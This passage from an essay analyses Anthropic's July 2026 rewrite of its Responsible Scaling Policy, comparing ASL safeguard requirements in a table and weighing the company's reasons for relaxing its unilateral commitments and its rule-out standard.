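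| Danger | Anthropic's requirement in 2025 | Anthropic's own plan in July 2026 | Its recommendation for the industry in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices making known biological or chemical weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous |
| Expert teams developing new weapons | ASL-4 expected, but not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |
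| Dramatically faster AI research | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Security research, central logs, alignment assessments and better jailbreak testing | Security near RAND's fourth level, and strict controls on insiders |

The threshold definitions also changed, so the rows compare similar dangers but not identical tests. In the last two rows, Anthropic has moved most of the protection against states from what it expected to require of itself to what it recommends for everyone.

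Anthropic chose to restructure its policy openly before its models reached ASL-4 and ASL-5, and gave three connected reasons. It could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at those levels. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

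In version 3.4, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the four-company example, with the further claim that pausing could make matters worse. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

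Ambiguous test results are the weakest reason for giving up a unilateral commitment. Anthropic had foreseen a long period of uncertainty in 2025, and under the rule-out standard it knew what to do in that period. Its precautions failed to persuade governments because the results were ambiguous, but that does not make the precautions less useful.

The difficulty of the higher standards is a better reason, though it shows a mistake in Anthropic's planning. In May 2025, the company wrote that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it warned that the stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. If a company promises safeguards it cannot build, it will eventually have to stop, break the promise or change it.

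Severe consequences can also distort an assessment. If concluding that a model has crossed a threshold would force the company to stop for years, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that it hasn't. A policy with milder consequences may produce more candid reports, but the reports protect people only if someone acts on them.

The rewrite also weakened the rule-out standard. For automated AI research, Anthropic now considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, so it no longer has to act as though a model has crossed the threshold when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic still recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety, but it commits to meeting that standard itself only when it has a clear lead over competitors. Without such a lead, it may continue with a model that it cannot show to be safe if its executives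 judge that the benefits justify the risk.

Anthropic could have kept the old rule and relied on its exception for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. To use the exception, it would have had to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. Waiting until it needed the exception would have preserved the commitment for longer, but the company would have had to decide under pressure, perhaps with a finished model ready to launch. Changing the policy early avoided that pressure, but it meant giving up the commitment before anyone knew whether the exception would be needed.

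The rewrite therefore supports the critics' main concern, that a company can relax a voluntary commitment when it becomes burdensome. It does not show that Anthropic acted in bad faith, since a company that cared only about reducing risk would also have thought of the same reasons. A company could help outsiders tell a correction from a convenient retreat by stating, with every change, whether any current model would have crossed the old threshold. It could also apply the old rule to the next model before the new one takes effect, so that it could not relax a threshold to release a model already waiting.
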